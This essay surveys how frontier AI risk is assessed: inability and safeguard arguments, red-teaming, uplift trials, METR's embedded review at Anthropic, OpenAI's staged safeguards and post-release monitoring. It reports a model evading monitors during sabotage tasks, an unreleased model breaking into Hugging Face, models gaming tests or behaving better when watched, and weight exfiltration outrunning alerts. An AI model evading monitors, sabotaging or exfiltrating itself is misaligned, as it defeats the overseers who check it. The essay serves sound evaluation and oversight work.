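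Developers still claim that their models can't automate AI research. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and thought that it probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. The evidence for such claims can be weak. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

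METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The second reason is available only after release, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model.

The argument that a model is incapable of secret sabotage is getting narrower. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth or the situational awareness for it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI can therefore still argue inability, but only for the harder tasks.

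### What red-teaming has to show instead

In the next kind of argument, the developer assumes that the model has the dangerous ability and argues that safeguards will prevent the harm. Lawrence Chan of METR described this argument to the publication Transformer as "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the High capability level needs such safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

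A red team's job depends on which argument its tests are meant to support. For an inability argument, testers switch off refusals and help the model as much as they can, and the model's failure is the evidence. Testing a safeguard argument means leaving every protection on and attacking the product with the accounts, time and patience a criminal might have. If the testers get through, the developer can fix the weakness and let them try again, whereas an ability is much harder to remove once testers have found it.

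OpenAI described two ways Astra could lead to serious harm. A malicious user might get its help with an attack, or the model might attack something without permission. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse would be far too many if refusals were the only protection, but OpenAI also runs classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse) and investigates suspicious activity later.

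A second layer of defense adds less protection if it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose 85 of 1,000 attacks get past the model's refusals, and a classifier misses 5% of attacks overall. If the classifier's misses are unrelated to the model's, about 4 attacks get past both. But a disguise that gets an attack past the model may also get it past the classifier. If the classifier misses 40% of the attacks that got past the model, 34 get past both. Red-teamers therefore have to attack the whole system, because testing each layer separately doesn't measure this overlap.

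A developer can defend imperfect safeguards by arguing that a jailbreak takes long enough to find that the company will notice the attempt. It could hardly argue that nobody will find one, because the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested by December 2025. If monitoring has a 30% chance of catching an attacker in each hour, an attack that takes 10 minutes to develop escapes detection 94% of the time, while one that takes 7 hours escapes only 8% of the time. These figures are too optimistic if the attacker can spread the work over many accounts or develop the attack on another model first.

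For the second route, OpenAI tested what Astra does when it meets a restriction. In one test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had just rejected one of its proposed actions. The weakness of a propensity test like this is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Control evaluations avoid relying on good behaviour by assuming that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards and testing whether it can.

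A safeguard argument therefore still includes an inability claim, that neither the user nor the model can get around the safeguards. Safeguards have to improve as models do, or this claim will fail too. Developers that publish a model's weights mostly can't use this argument, because users can train away the refusals and run the model without monitoring.

### Measuring how much a model helps people

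Uplift trials measure whether people do a job better with a model's help. They rely less on a proxy than benchmarks do, since a benchmark only tests whether the model can answer questions about the job.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which every participant had to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time. With Fable 5, they reached the eight-hour result of the Opus group after about 4.4 hours:

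speed-up = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Every participant gets a model, so the design avoids a problem METR had in its earlier trial, when some developers didn't want to work without AI. But the result compares only the two models. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they are without AI, Fable 5 makes them about 2.7 times as fast, but the pilot can't measure how much Opus 4.6 speeds people up.

A large saving in time can also correspond to a small improvement in the result. Suppose each doubling of working time cuts the program's running time by 10%. Someone who works 1.8 times as fast then finishes the day with a program that takes about 8.5% less time to run. The threat determines which figure matters. A developer worried about faster AI research should look at the time saved, while one worried about novices making weapons needs to know whether people succeed where they would otherwise fail.

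Trials of that second kind need many more people, because success is rare. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and a model raises this to 10%. Researchers need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person spends six weeks in the laboratory, the trial takes about 100 person-years. With about 70 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect only an increase to 20% or more.

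A small biology trial that finds no difference between participants with and without the model is weak evidence that the model gives no dangerous help. Researchers also have to use a harmless procedure in place of the dangerous one, so the trial still relies on a proxy, though a closer one than a quiz. A developer that releases a new model every few months may have replaced the tested model before the trial ends.

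### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator can also examine what AI is already doing at the company that builds it. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Examining one danger at one company therefore took about 27 person-weeks.

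METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

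When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and the figure of 1.9 too high. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 on the central estimate. No benchmark can supply this figure, because a score doesn't show whether a model improved because of AI's help, more staff or more computing power. METR needed the interviews and internal records to make even a rough guess.

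Access to unreleased models also mattered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks that adding the internal models makes this view untenable. Recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An evaluator who tested only released products could have missed the acceleration.

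But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, since helping competitors speed up could increase the risk METR was studying, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would want the same redactions. METR was allowed to disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers know where the public argument has gaps but can't check the missing evidence.

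### Safety cases and staged review at OpenAI

A safety case combines test scores with such evidence in one argument, and the developer must state what each part is supposed to prove. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

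OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Engineers can often predict a new aircraft's behavior from the physics of its parts, but a new AI model may behave in ways that nobody saw in the last one, so parts of an old safety case may not apply to it. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those of the time.

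On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described safeguards for three stages, with a review before a model moves to the next one.

1. **Research.** OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training has no internet connection and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.
2. **Use by staff.** OpenAI tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely.
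3. **Release.** OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

Unlike a single test before release, a staged process can produce evidence at each stage for the next while fewer people are exposed to the model. It also protects against harm during development, which a release test comes too late to prevent. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring it, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed to the company underestimating what the model could do. A staged process is open to the same mistake if the company uses capability scores from one stage to choose the safeguards for the next.

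OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. That may be soon enough for an attack that takes hours, but a model that can send its own weights to an outside computer in a few minutes could finish before the alert, so OpenAI also needs the isolation.

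### Monitoring after release

OpenAI continues to monitor Astra after customers have access to it. Whenever Astra uses tools, a monitoring system checks its reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may be able to review the action, but for customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops. OpenAI expects some of the stopped tasks to be legitimate.

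False alarms are a serious problem because real misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model does 100 million tasks and seriously misbehaves in 1,000 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones will raise about 100,900 alarms. Only 900 of these are real, so staff would have to investigate about 112 alarms for each real case they found.

Monitoring can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but it can't inform the initial decision to release a model, because the evidence arrives after people have started using it. The monitors also need red-teaming. Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of the previous model, Sol, so a monitor that raises no alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it was for Sol.

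### Anthropic's decision of 10 November

Anthropic recently had to decide whether it had crossed its threshold for automated research, which no single test measures. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

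Doubling the pace of progress is a stricter condition than doubling researchers' productivity. If researchers write code twice as fast but still wait as long for training runs, progress speeds up by less than a factor of two.

| Date in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|
| August | In its public risk report, Anthropic puts the acceleration below a factor of 2. |
| 26 October | In the filing for its share offering, it warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. |
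| 2 November | In an amended filing, it adds that this has already happened, and that it may "imminently" meet the threshold. |
| 5 November | METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before. |
| 9 November | In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judges that this model has not met the threshold, but calls the judgment uncertain. |
| 10 November | In a second amendment, it announces that it has met the threshold. |

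The last two statements are compatible. The system card is about one model, while Anthropic based the later decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and explicitly not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because its condition is that the company "observe or expect" a doubling.

Test scores still supply most of the public evidence for the faster trend, and tests of Mythos 5.2 support the judgment that it can't replace the research staff. But the scores couldn't show whether the pace had doubled, because the threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

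The figures for the summer were just as close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of its August report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so the choice between "less than 2" and "about 2" affected what readers understood more than it reflected the data.

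Clearer scores would have taken time. Suppose an index normally rises 12 points a year, and individual models score about 3 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles today, the index will be only 3 points higher than expected after three months, which is within the usual scatter. After a year the difference will be 12 points and easy to see, but by then the company will have done a year of faster research without the precautions the threshold was meant to trigger.

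Acting on an expectation is therefore reasonable when it leads to more caution. If its forecast is wrong, Anthropic will have taken some precautions too early. But it would be dangerous for a company to use a private forecast to declare that its models would stay below a threshold. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has not identified the future models it has in mind or published how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share.

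The decision's practical effects are also unclear. Two days afterwards, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy describes plans to record all critical AI development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Meeting the threshold also calls for more red-teaming, although red-teaming didn't establish that the company had met it. Anthropic aims to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws.

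### Do these methods really replace tests?

One objection is that most of this evidence still comes from red-teaming and benchmarks. METR's acceleration estimate uses an index of benchmark scores. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview (METR, 2026). OpenAI's staged process uses the company's strongest models to keep attacking its sandboxes. If models recognise these tests or cheat on them, the resulting errors carry over into the new arguments.

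The objection is correct, but the new methods can work with less from each test. An inability argument needs a reliable upper limit on what the model can do. A trend needs only scores that are comparable over time, and a safeguard test needs a realistic attacker. Other evidence can also show that a score is inaccurate. If a model does poorly on research benchmarks but staff have recorded it completing research projects, the benchmarks probably understate its ability.

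Judgment is harder to avoid. METR's figure of 80% is a guess, and informed people read the same evidence differently. Cotra concluded from the report by METR colleagues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic relied partly on what it expected from future models. Benchmarks also involve judgment, for example about which tasks to include, but another team can check a benchmark result by rerunning it, whereas nobody else can repeat fifteen confidential interviews.

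The methods also depend on the company's cooperation. METR tested Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before their release, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the published summaries, though METR approved the final text. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. It was assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and stated that it was not checking whether the company had complied with any particular threshold.

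Evaluators have already used company statements to support ordinary tests. METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading (METR, 2025). Such statements can strengthen a test result, but only if they are true and complete. Alan Chan of the research group GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models", as Gioino reported. Chan was particularly concerned that companies test models under conditions that may not match how their own staff use them.

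Letting outside assessors work inside the company could help with that. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The rules cover secure work on site, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. By talking to employees, assessors can find out whether staff use a model in ways the tests leave out. They would still need the company's permission to assess the next model.
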